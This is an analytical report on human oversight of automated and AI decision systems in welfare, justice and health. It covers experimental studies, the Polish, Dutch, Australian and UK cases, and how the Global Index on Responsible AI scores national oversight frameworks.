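Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, studied decisions about releasing defendants before trial. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to predict how likely each defendant was to miss a court date or face a new arrest. Participants who also saw a machine learning model's prediction were more accurate than those who didn't, but they still did worse than the model alone, and they could not tell how accurate they or the model were. In response to the model's score, they also raised their risk predictions more readily for black defendants and lowered them more readily for white ones.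 Testing the model by itself would not have revealed this disparity, because it arose partly from how people used the model.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) then studied the decisions that follow from such predictions. Their 2,140 participants, again members of the public, made decisions about either pretrial release or government loans for home improvements. Seeing a risk score changed how much weight they gave to risk. This shift increased the racial disparity in pretrial detention by 1.9% and reduced the loan aid they granted by 8.3%.

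An officer who decides on hardship payments could go wrong in the same way. Even an accurate fraud score may lead the officer to think mainly about the chance of fraud and less about whether the family can buy food. An auditor who checked only the score's accuracy would miss this problem.

Real officials don't always respond so strongly. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly varied whether a judge saw a pretrial risk score, and the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues later found in the same trial that the score did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the score would have made them less accurate. Ignoring advice is therefore not always a loss, although it mostly was at Penda's clinics.

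Officials may also accept advice that suits them and ignore the rest. The public administration researchers Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to accept it from an algorithm than from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. In the experiment with 904 members of the public, however, people were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

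This pattern did not appear among the 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, described below, and they suspect the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may reflect that moment more than how civil servants generally behave. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found a milder form of selective trust among 124 Dutch police officers, who trusted recommendations that matched their own professional judgement.

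Selective trust is hard to see in an agency's records. Suppose a caseworker believes that young men in casual jobs hide their earnings. The caseworker approves every overpayment flag against them, but reads the payslips when the software flags a retired nurse. The overall number of overrides looks reasonable, even though nearly all the uncorrected errors fall on the young men.

### Do overseers prevent discrimination?

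The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human review with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). Participants had to pick one of two applicants. None took part as public officials, but the choice resembles many that officials make.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Each also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers trained two versions of a decision support program on these results. The "generic" version used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair"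 version left out gender and nationality.

The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. A third of the professionals had no software, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one. The screen showed a grade for each applicant and for each characteristic the grade was based on. The researchers told the professionals which version they had, and warned those with the generic version that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They also paid the professionals according to how well a chosen applicant had done, which gave them a reason to choose carefully.

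Even when the software recommended one applicant as strongly as possible, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair version than the generic one, and rated the two as equally fair. The table compares the applicants they chose with those the software recommended.

| Task and software | Average result of the applicants chosen | Average result of the applicants recommended |
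|---|---|---|
| Lending, no software | 109.1 points repaid | – |
| Lending, fair version | 107.2 points | 114.9 points |
| Lending, generic version | 109.8 points | 119.8 points |
| Hiring, no software | 59.1 sums solved | – |
| Hiring, fair version | 59.9 sums | 61.2 sums |
| Hiring, generic version | 59.9 sums | 64.8 sums |

Without software, the professionals chose no better than chance, and software did not help them. The table probably overstates what they gave up by not following the software, because the researchers did not set aside a separate group of applicants for testing, which can make a program look better than it is. The fair version's hiring advice was also of little use, since the applicants it recommended solved about as many sums as the average applicant (61).

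The professionals largely ignored the software, but its bias still affected their decisions. When working alone, they slightly favoured women. Being a woman matched against a man raised an applicant's chance of selection from about 50% to 54%, other things being equal. The conference version of the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that this preference disappeared with the fair version of the software and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The researchers are more cautious in the longer report's detailed analysis, where they write that both versions reduced the existing bias against men and describe the reversal only among male professionals.

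The result for nationality is clearer. Professionals with the generic version chose fewer Italians, and the shift was larger among Italian professionals, who had not been biased against Italians when they worked alone. Biased advice can evidently sway a reviewer who does not share the bias. The fair version, which removed nationality from the software, did not change German professionals' preference for German applicants.

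Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals afterwards. Most saw themselves as representing their employer, and they put its interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software, and said that without feedback they could not judge whether their decisions or the software's were right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the unit behind the experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. A welfare office could do this only if it first found out what happened to the people it refused.

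The low rate of agreement may not carry over to other settings. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites *No Thoughts Just AI*, an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with advice from a simulated AI system that favoured candidates of a particular race. Participants favoured the same group as the software up to 90% of the time when its advice was biased, but chose candidates of all races at equal rates when they had unbiased advice or none. Nobody has established why the two results differ so much. The European professionals had just stated their own preferences and seen them set out in a table, which may have encouraged them to rely on their own views. An agency would have to test its own staff to know how they respond to advice.

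### Poland: clerks who could change the result

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three categories. The software gave points for facts such as age, sex, education and time out of work, and for the person's answers about looking for a job. It used a fixed scoring scheme, not machine learning. The category determined what help a person could get. People in the third category, whom the software placed furthest from employment, were eligible for very few programmes.

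The clerk who conducted the interview could change the category. Clerks did so in 0.58% of cases, according to labour ministry data published in 2015 by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The figure covers roughly the first year of the scheme, so it may not hold for later years. It also leaves out any cases in which a clerk who disagreed with a result reworded an answer to get a different category without recording a change.

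A count of overrides does not measure how carefully the clerks worked, but it does limit how many errors they can have corrected. Suppose the questionnaire put 4% of people in the wrong category, the error rate in the earlier worked example. Among 10,000 people, that would be 400 errors, and clerks would have changed 58 categories. Even if every change was right, they corrected at most about one error in seven. They could have corrected nearly all the errors only if the questionnaire was wrong less than 1% of the time, which is hard to believe of a scheme that reduced people's working lives to three categories.

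The clerks were well placed to notice mistakes because they met the person face to face. If someone mentioned a job interview the following week, the clerk could see that the third category made no sense. According to Polish researchers and campaigners, clerks still left the result alone because they had little time, some feared trouble with their supervisors, and some believed the computer was more objective than they were. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the clerks had causal power but lacked the conditions for using it.

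Unemployed people could not appeal against their category. The country's human rights commissioner challenged the scheme, and in 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not a minister, had to define what data job centres could collect for profiling. The government therefore abolished the scheme the following year. The ruling concerned the legal basis for the data, so the court did not have to decide whether the clerks' review was good enough.

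### The Netherlands: reviewers who did not know the reason

The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, used a self-learning model from 2013 to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. One of the factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

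A risk score is difficult to disprove when it comes without a reason. If the software flags a possible undeclared second job, an official can look for one, find nothing and close the file. With only a "high risk" label, the official has nothing specific to rule out and may keep looking until something turns up. Officials often did find something in childcare benefit files, such as a missing signature or a small contribution that the parents had failed to pay.

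These small faults were ruinous because the authority applied the law as all or nothing. Parents who could not account for part of their childcare costs had to repay the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until 2019. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents.

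If officials had seen the reasons for a score, they might have realised that nationality was one of them and reported it, but this is far from certain. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had also used nationality, independently of the model, when it searched for organised fraud. Gaudeul and colleagues similarly found that a reviewer is a poor safeguard against a bias that the organisation shares.

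In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote in a memo that it had acted improperly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. She had reported the problem through the proper channel, but her superiors did not follow her advice and she had no power to make anyone act. The memo became public only in 2020.

The algorithm was one of several ways in which a family could come under suspicion, although many accounts blame it for the whole scandal. The parents in Palmen's memo came under suspicion because they used a particular childminding agency, and a special anti-fraud team had stopped benefits for the agency's customers as a group. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many families were harmed through each route. The repayment rule then made the damage severe, however the suspicion had arisen.

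### Australia: debts that no official had checked

From 2015 to 2019, an Australian scheme popularly known as Robodebt claimed back supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. Before Robodebt, compliance officers usually investigated when the two did not match, for instance by asking an employer for pay records. Under the new scheme, the agency wrote to ask the person to explain the difference online. If they did not reply or could not find old payslips, the computer divided their annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt.

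A simplified example shows why this went wrong. Suppose a casual worker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half, when they earned nothing and correctly reported no income. Their annual income was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. The system therefore treated them as having earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, it would calculate an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, and the worker would receive a demand for A$5,850 despite owing nothing.

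An officer with the payslips would have seen the error at once, but the scheme removed that officer and left the recipient to disprove the debt, sometimes with records from several years earlier. It also increased the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people.

Some officials knew the method was unsound. The Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not comply with social security law. The proposal that went to cabinet left out that advice. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior managers that the agency was claiming money people did not owe, but her warning had little effect. That year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals,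 ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and because the tribunal did not publish such rulings, other recipients could not rely on them.

Outside scrutiny also failed for a time to stop Robodebt, which the Royal Commission called "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to the commission, the departments involved misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman about the legal advice during the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

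The government has since refunded the debts, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. In November 2023 it accepted the Commission's 56 recommendations, some only in principle, but rejected a closing suggestion to make cabinet papers easier to obtain. The Commission wanted a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, a clear way to have them reviewed, and publication of the rules behind such systems so that independent experts could examine them. It also proposed that the government consider creating a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government began consulting on a legal framework in November 2024.

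Robodebt was simple automation that matched two sets of records and divided by 26. It did not use machine learning, so the case gives no evidence about automation bias, models that nobody can explain, or how often a person would catch a machine learning system's mistakes. Several people predicted Robodebt's errors, which anyone could have foreseen by reading the formula.

Robodebt does show what can happen when an agency removes the person who gathers evidence and shifts that work to people worse placed to do it. The risk is the same whether the agency uses a simple formula or an advanced model. The case is also a warning against rules that apply only to AI. The EU's AI Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so a similar scheme in the EU could fall outside Article 14. Canada's directive, by contrast, applies to automated decision systems whether or not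 they use machine learning.

Bringing back the officers would not have been enough if their managers had told them to use the same averages, because the formula was unlawful and would have produced the same debts whether a person or a computer applied it. Later versions of the scheme gave recipients more help from staff but still relied on averaging when payslips were missing.

### The United Kingdom: an error that a social worker caught

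British councils face a newer form of the problem, because their staff can use AI without anyone deciding that they should. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and people from charities and similar groups between June and August 2025, focusing on services for children with special educational needs and disabilities.

One participant described a social worker who used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to summarise a care assessment. She read the summary and found that it "called out something completely different" from the assessment. The participant said that if the social worker had not read it, the person being assessed might not have received the right care plan.

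The social worker's review succeeded where the Dutch officials' could not because she could compare the software's output with the original. She also had a reason to care about the result and the freedom to reject it. But this is an anecdote that the researchers heard second-hand. Nobody can say how many wrong summaries other social workers have accepted, because a mistake that nobody catches goes unreported and ends up in a care plan that looks like any other.

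The other interviews suggest that this safeguard is fragile. One participant reported that more than a thousand users a month accessed ChatGPT from a council's network. Others said that staff secretly used such tools and pasted confidential case notes into them. A manager who does not know that software wrote a summary cannot arrange for anyone to check it, and a parent who challenges a care plan will not know to ask whether software was used. One conscientious person may still provide oversight, but there is no determination in the sense used earlier, because nobody with authority chose to use the tool for that purpose.

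Banning the tools may not solve this. Only 3% of councils that responded to a 2025 consultation had banned generative AI completely on their devices. Several participants thought excessive caution made matters worse, because staff who wait too long for an approved tool use an unapproved one. A council that wants social workers to check summaries against the original would do better to provide a suitable tool and say so openly. Otherwise, its written policy may not help much. One participant described theirs as long-winded, full of jargon and buried somewhere.

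Participants also described what Lyu and colleagues call a "liability mismatch", in which the people formally responsible for overseeing AI are not the ones with the authority or ability to act. This can lead to the misplaced blame that Elish described.

Even a careful social worker would find some errors hard to see. Parents fear that support plans drafted with AI will all start to look the same and lose what is particular about their child. A generic plan may contain no false statements, so comparing it with the assessment line by line may not reveal the problem. Someone would have to read many plans together to notice it. One participant saw an advantage in AI tools, because a council can monitor them for bias but cannot inspect the bias in a person's head. The council can do this monitoring only if it records where staff use the tools.

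### Absent, uninformed and unused review

An agency investigating a failure should ask who could have stopped it, what they knew, and what happened if they tried. The answers differ sharply between the cases.

| Case | Who could have stopped an error in time | What they knew | What happened when people objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: review absent | No official before the debt arose, only the recipient | The recipient's own work history, often without payslips | Managers kept the scheme despite warnings from staff and a tribunal member |
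| Netherlands: review uninformed | The official who examined the flagged file | The file, but not the reason for the flag | Superiors did not act on a legal adviser's memo |
| Poland: power to override unused | The clerk at the interview | The person's answers and circumstances | A clerk's change took effect, but clerks rarely made one |
| UK near miss: review used | The social worker | The original assessment | The social worker caught the wrong summary in time |

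A rule that "a human must review each decision" would have changed the Australian scheme the most. Dutch officials and Polish clerks already reviewed cases, so their agencies could have claimed to comply. The Dutch officials needed to know why each case was flagged, while the Polish clerks needed time and managers who treated a justified change as part of the job. More information would probably have helped the clerks little, since they could already talk to the person concerned.

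These remedies deal with mistakes in individual cases but do much less about a bad rule. A fully informed Dutch official would still have had to demand the whole benefit back over a small fault, and a Polish clerk who moved someone out of the third category could not create a training place for them. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which people monitor many results and redesign the system. Taylor and Palmen saw that the problem went beyond single cases, but neither had the authority to redesign the system.

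Courts, ombudsmen and parliaments eventually corrected failures that agency staff could not, but slowly. The Polish ruling came four years after profiling began, Robodebt ran for about four years, and the Dutch parliamentary inquiry reported seven years after the tax authority introduced its model. An agency could shorten the delay by treating each successful appeal as possible evidence of a fault in the whole system. If the Australian government had applied Carney's first ruling to everyone whose debt was calculated by income averaging, it could have stopped the scheme more than two years earlier.

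Near misses like the British one could be a cheaper source of warnings. Hospitals and airlines have long collected reports of mistakes that staff caught just in time, because the next person may not catch them. Lyu and colleagues heard that near misses and error rates rarely come up when councils discuss AI. A council that asked social workers to report wrong summaries, without blaming them for using the tool, would learn what kinds of errors to expect. It would still need random checks, like those suggested for clinical notes, to find errors nobody had noticed.

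## Do national AI strategies include human oversight?

Australia, the Netherlands and Poland introduced their schemes before UNESCO's member states adopted the principle of human oversight and determination in 2021. Many governments have since published a national AI strategy, which is a plan for developing, using and governing AI that usually has no legal force. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) found in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* that 72 of 135 countries had an official document covering the principle by September 2025. But many of those documents are laws or guidelines, not strategies, and at most 35 of the countries showed any sign of acting on them.

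A national AI strategy can include human oversight at four levels. Suppose a ministry plans to use software to administer housing benefit. At the first level, the strategy only mentions human oversight, typically in a list of values. At the second, it defines oversight, for instance by stating that a caseworker must be able to reject a recommendation before a payment stops. At the third, it assigns duties and money, for instance by giving a particular agency a deadline and a budget for training caseworkers. At the fourth, there is evidence of practice, such as a published audit of how caseworkers review their files. A mention alone does little for a claimant, so a count of strategies that mention oversight can be misleading.

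### How the Global Index scores a country

The Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) surveys how governments govern AI. For its second edition (2026), researchers in each country looked for public evidence from November 2023 to September 2025, and other researchers checked their work. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology*, explain how they turned this evidence into scores.

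"Human Oversight and Determination" is one of 17 policy topics. A country can earn up to 22 points on each topic, and the researchers convert the total to a scale from 0 to 100. Up to 16 points come from laws, policies, strategies and guidelines, which the researchers call frameworks. Up to six more come from government-led initiatives, such as a training programme or a new supervisory body. Each initiative earns two points, and at most three count.

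Most of the framework points depend on the type of document. A binding law earns 12 points, a guideline earns 7 and a draft earns 1. A framework can earn up to one more point for each of four features: applying across all sectors, following a consultation, providing for its own implementation, and covering the topic fully. The researchers deduct a tenth if it exempts defence and security. If a country has only one framework on a topic, they also halve its score if it applies only to the state or only to everyone else.

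How fully a document covers oversight is therefore worth at most one point in 22. A country with a binding law that earns every available point, except that it covers oversight only partially, gets 15.5 points, or 70 out of 100, even if nobody has acted on the law. A country with a guideline for all sectors that covers oversight fully, and three initiatives to carry it out, scores lower, with 15 points, or 68 out of 100.

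The two countries score almost the same, although the first has done nothing in practice. There is a case for this scoring, because a claimant can take an agency to court for breaking a law but usually not for ignoring a guideline. The researchers also average the scores when a country has two frameworks. If the first country added the second country's guideline to its law, its score could fall from 70 to 56, even though its caseworkers would have clearer instructions.

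A country's overall rank is an even weaker guide to its oversight, because oversight accounts for only 3% of the total score, which also reflects such things as AI literacy, labour rights and low-carbon electricity. Norway came first with 75 out of 100, but could have done so with a mediocre record on oversight. Adeleke and colleagues also state that they assess whether governance measures exist and what they contain, not whether they work.

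### Where the frameworks are

The table shows numbers of countries, converted from the percentages for this topic in Adams and colleagues' annex. The initiatives column includes countries that have an initiative but no framework.

| Region | Countries surveyed | With an adopted framework on oversight | With an initiative on oversight | Average score on oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 32 | 27 | 12 | 58 |
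| Middle East | 10 | 7 | 3 | 37 |
| Northern America | 2 | 2 | 1 | 63 |
| Asia and Oceania | 30 | 13 | 9 | 26 |
| South and Central America | 14 | 6 | 3 | 31 |
| Africa | 39 | 15 | 5 | 24 |
| Caribbean | 8 | 2 | 2 | 17 |
| World | 135 | 72 | 35 | 34 |

On paper, governments cover human oversight more widely than most topics. Of the countries surveyed, 72 (53%) have a framework for it, compared with an average of 42% across the 17 topics. Only transparency is covered by more countries (78), and retraining for workers is covered by as many as oversight.

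In Africa, more countries have a framework on oversight than on any other topic. Data protection law is a likely reason. A 2024 Ethiopian law, for example, lets people request human intervention in a decision made by software alone and contest the result. Nigeria's Data Protection Act also restricts such decisions. A country can therefore have a rule on oversight before it has an AI strategy.

Similarly, Europe's figure is high partly because Adams and colleagues accepted the EU's AI Act, data protection regulation and Digital Services Act as national frameworks in every member state, for ten topics that include oversight. An EU country therefore counts as having a framework on oversight even if its own strategy never mentions the subject, and even though the AI Act's oversight duties for public benefits do not apply yet. By the researchers' count, the survey covered 21 EU countries. About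 45% of the other 114 countries had a framework on oversight.

The report also states that 73 countries have a national AI policy or equivalent. This figure and the 72 count different things in different sets of countries, so together they don't show that nearly every strategy includes oversight. A somewhat better comparison is with the 104 countries that have adopted a framework on at least one of the 17 topics, of which about 69% cover oversight. Those frameworks include laws and guidelines as well as strategies, so the 69% is the share of countries that have adopted the principle in at least one framework. The share of strategies that include it could be considerably lower.

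### How much of it is binding, and how much is practice?

At most 35 of the 72 countries with a framework on oversight, or 49%, can show evidence of putting it into practice, because only 35 countries have an initiative on oversight. The average across all topics is 55%. Countries are therefore more likely to have a framework on oversight than on most other topics, but less likely than average to put it into practice.

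On average, there was evidence of implementation in 55% of cases, but the share was 66% in the Global North and 45% in the Global South. Adams and colleagues define the Global North as the countries that the UN classes as developed. For oversight in Africa, the share was at most one in three.

These figures may overstate governments' progress, because the evidence behind them can be modest. Training courses and workshops were the most common activities across all topics, and the researchers found them in 70 countries. Only 28 countries had set up an independent oversight body, and only 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation. Training can be useful, but it did not stop the doctors in Pakistan from following many of the chatbot's errors. An independent body that can inspect a welfare office's files is stronger evidence than training that oversight works.

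The researchers may also have missed good practice because they relied on public evidence. An agency that trains its caseworkers well may never publish anything about it. Governments that publish a lot will tend to look better than equally careful governments that don't.

Legal force is even more uneven than implementation. Where a framework covered a topic, it was binding in 58% of cases in the Global North but only 22% in the Global South. In the Middle East, seven of the ten countries have a framework on oversight, one of the highest shares in the world, but only about 6% of the region's coverage across all topics is binding. A claimant there could probably cite the principle of oversight in a complaint but would struggle to enforce it.

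The gap is growing, mainly because of EU law. Between the two editions, there were 76 recorded cases of a country gaining binding rules on a topic, 67 of them in the Global North. The AI Act alone produced 51. About three-quarters of the new AI frameworks that governments approved during the study period were non-binding.

Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, argues in a foreword to the report that poorer countries have the legal skill to write binding rules but lack bargaining power, because they depend on foreign suppliers for technology they cannot yet replace. Adams and colleagues similarly describe governments that want to attract investment and secure access to computing infrastructure. This explanation is plausible, since a health ministry with only one possible supplier can hardly insist on a redesign. But the Index does not test it, and there are exceptions.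 Peru, for example, also depends on imported technology but has adopted one of the most extensive sets of binding AI rules in the Global South.

### Has coverage grown since 2024?

Scores from the first edition of the Index, published in 2024, are not comparable with those from 2026 because Adeleke and colleagues changed the topics, the weights and the treatment of drafts. The researchers do allow comparisons of whether a framework exists and whether it is binding, and oversight is one of the topics that carried over directly.

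Across the 130 countries in both editions, the average number of topics with a framework rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the Global North. According to IDFI, a Georgian organisation that promotes open government, human oversight was the only topic in the earlier, 2024 edition on which none of 12 countries, including Georgia, Ukraine, Moldova and Uzbekistan, had any government framework or initiative.

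Some governments in Central Asia have since introduced measures for human oversight. Kyrgyzstan's Digital Code of 2025 lets people object to automated decisions and appeal to a regulator or a court. Kazakhstan's plan for using AI in schools and colleges, adopted in September 2025, makes human oversight part of teachers' responsibility for protecting pupils. The plan is narrow, but it may be more useful to a teacher than a general statement in a national strategy because it assigns this responsibility to a particular profession.

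### Do governments apply the principle to themselves?

Public services are the weakest area of the Index, with government frameworks in 31% of cases, compared with an average of 42%. This matters for oversight because claimants need more than a caseworker with the power to reject a recommendation. The table shows how many countries cover some of their other needs.

| Topic | What it can do for a claimant | Countries with a framework | Countries with an initiative |
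|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight and determination | Someone can reject the software's recommendation | 72 | 35 |
| Public sector skills | Staff know enough to question the output | 66 | 78 |
| Redress and remedy | The claimant can challenge the decision | 58 | 33 |
| Public procurement | The agency can demand test results before it buys | 35 | 24 |
| Disclosure of government algorithms | The claimant can find out that the agency uses software | 24 | 22 |

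Three times as many countries have a framework on oversight as require their agencies to disclose the algorithms they use. Many governments therefore accept that people should oversee AI but do not have to reveal where they use it. Caseworkers can still review individual files, but auditors, journalists and claimants' lawyers have a much harder task because they cannot examine software they do not know about.

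Some governments have gone further than statements of principle. The Netherlands, where the childcare benefits scandal took place, now has a public register of government algorithms. A Colombian directive of September 2025 obliges the state to publish each algorithmic system's purpose, the data it uses and who developed it. Australia's 2024 framework for AI in government asks agencies that buy a system to assess whether their staff understand how it operates, and to arrange for the supplier to share its knowledge. This comes closer to securing oversight than a statement of principle does, because the agency considers what reviewers need to know before it signs the contract.

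The public oversight that UNESCO's text calls for is also limited. According to Adams and colleagues, governments consulted civil society organisations on 37 of the 73 national AI policies, but only 25 of the policies give these organisations a continuing role. A welfare rights group may therefore be able to comment on a draft policy but have no formal way to report mistakes made by the resulting system.

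Good documents also do not stop a government from misusing AI. The researchers found credible evidence in 35 countries of government AI uses that pose an unacceptable risk to rights or democracy, and more than half of the countries' cases involved mass biometric surveillance, such as face recognition in public places. Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom are on the list, although all three score fairly well overall. This does not show that their frameworks are useless, because journalists and campaigners can uncover misuse more easily in open countries. A country may be missing from the list only because nobody there was able to look.

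### Do health strategies include it?

The Global Index cannot show how many governments have adopted UNESCO's stricter rule that a human makes the final decision in health care. Adeleke and colleagues matched their topics to the parts of UNESCO's Recommendation, but no topic is specific to the chapter on health. A country could get the top score for oversight with a general law and have no policy on who should check an AI system's reading of a scan.

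In a survey published by WHO's European office in November 2025, only four of the 50 countries that replied had a national AI strategy specifically for health, and 14 had ethical guidelines. But 32 were already using AI to assist with diagnosis, so at least 28 were doing so without a health-specific strategy.

Those 28 countries may still have rules on oversight in a general AI strategy, a law on medical devices or a hospital's own procedures. A health strategy, in turn, may do no more than mention human oversight. The survey's clearest finding is that in most of the region, a doctor who wants to know when to overrule an AI system will not find the answer in a national plan for AI in health.

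Frameworks for evaluating clinical AI have a similar gap. A review found that they covered human oversight less than any other UNESCO principle, at 24.4%. These frameworks are not national strategies, so the figure doesn't measure what governments have promised. It does suggest that a ministry adopting an existing framework could easily choose one that checks the software's accuracy but not whether a doctor can correct it.

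### What individual governments have adopted

The United Kingdom's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published in January 2025, makes 50 recommendations, mostly about computing power, data, skills and faster adoption of AI. It encourages public services to try out AI tools and quickly expand the successful ones, but none of the recommendations specifies when a person must make a decision. A month later, the government published a playbook for officials who use AI, and one of its ten principles is to keep meaningful human control at the right stages. The playbook also calls for people to validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced.

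The playbook partly defines the principle, but it is non-binding guidance. It does not give a benefits office more staff for validation, and the action plan's emphasis on speed could lead managers to do less of it. The binding protection is in the data protection law described earlier.

American policy is similarly divided. In 2022 the White House published the non-binding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Its five principles included access to a human alternative when an automated system fails someone. The next administration changed direction in 2025 with an executive order that rescinded earlier AI directives and set a policy of strengthening American dominance in AI (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026). The three pillars of the AI Action Plan that followed in July 2025 are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, and none of them is about who decides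 a claimant's or patient's case.

But federal agencies were already subject to the oversight requirements of memorandum M-25-21 when the plan appeared. The health department's AI strategy of December 2025 applies the memorandum's minimum practices to the department's high-impact systems. The memorandum reaches the third level, at least for duties, because it sets out what agencies must do and by when. Adams and colleagues accordingly credit both countries in Northern America with a framework on oversight. Reading only the British and American action plans would give the false impression that neither government had a policy on the subject.

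India's electronics and IT ministry published voluntary AI governance guidelines in November 2025 that include human oversight under a principle called "People First". The 2026 edition of the Index does not cover them because they came out just after data collection ended. The next edition will cover the period up to September 2027.

In Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy, the plans for skills have the clearest backing. The strategy calls for wider AI literacy and teacher training, and a government programme supports this by aiming to train three million people in technical subjects. The strongest protection against decisions made by software alone, such as the refusal of an application, is in the Data Protection Act of 2023, which predates the strategy.

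Brazil has spread the principle across several documents. Its AI strategy directs agencies to consider transparency and data protection when they buy AI, and a separate handbook on generative AI for public servants covers human oversight and risk classification. An official using a chatbot to draft a decision is most likely to consult the handbook. Brazil also supports its rules on buying AI with an online platform developed by five government agencies. Only 15 of the 135 countries have both a policy and an initiative on procurement.

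Peru put human oversight into binding rules with a decree of September 2025, which implements an earlier AI law. The decree lists human oversight among its guiding principles and requires that AI-based systems be open to human review. It classes AI for employment, education and access to essential services as high-risk, and the organisations responsible must assess the effects on human rights beforehand. The government published the decree three weeks before the Index's data collection ended, so it was too soon to tell whether Peruvian officials had the time and information to carry out the reviews.

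## Does leaving oversight out of a strategy make people less safe?

The argument that leaving out oversight makes people less safe starts from the claim that a strategy shapes budgets, purchasing terms, staffing and training. If the strategy omits human oversight, the argument goes, the people who review AI outputs get too little time and authority. Errors then reach patients and claimants in large numbers, and nobody is clearly responsible for them. Each step is plausible, but the first has the weakest evidence. If any step fails, adding a paragraph on oversight to a strategy will not make people safer.

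### From the strategy to the caseworker's desk

Governments sometimes use strategies to assign work and money. In 2023, the British government began drafting a strategy for AI in the public sector. According to Computer Weekly's *Government needs realistic plan for adopting AI says NAO*, the draft committed every central department to producing a costed adoption plan by June 2024. Officials can include the hours that caseworkers will spend checking outputs in such a plan, but they may budget only for the software if the strategy never mentions checking.

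Egypt's National Council for AI, which developed the national strategy, later published a charter that requires the owner of an AI system to decide who may modify, stop or retire it. Rwanda's AI policy includes plans for procurement guidelines and for training the civil servants who will use or buy AI. The argument concerns duties like these, although a plan for training doesn't show that anyone has been trained.

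Strategies often achieve less than this. *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, concluded that the government's 2021 national strategy lacked a coherent plan for AI in public services. The watchdog's *Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI* reported that a later draft had not yet settled who was responsible for the work or how to fund it.

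Norway's 2020 strategy called for AI to respect human autonomy and control, and the country came first in the Global Index. But the National Audit Office of Norway's *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government* (2024) found that coordination was weak, that the responsible ministry had not been as proactive as it needed to be, and that agencies followed the ethical principles for AI to varying degrees. Including the principle in a strategy and putting a ministry in charge therefore does not ensure that agencies follow it.

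Many purchases also bypass the strategy. Robert Opp, chief digital officer of the UN Development Programme, writes in a foreword to Adams and colleagues' report that governments usually adopt AI gradually, through choices about suppliers, office software and procurement, rather than through one visible national decision. He adds that these choices often fall outside formal frameworks. For example, a welfare office might get a fraud-scoring tool in an update to case management software it already rents. Because no one signs a new contract, no one has an occasion to consult the strategy.

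The link between resources and review is better supported. Gaube and colleagues write that an organisation has to set up human oversight deliberately, by choosing people for the role, training them and giving them a place in its structure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly treats oversight as more a problem of organisational design than of screen design.

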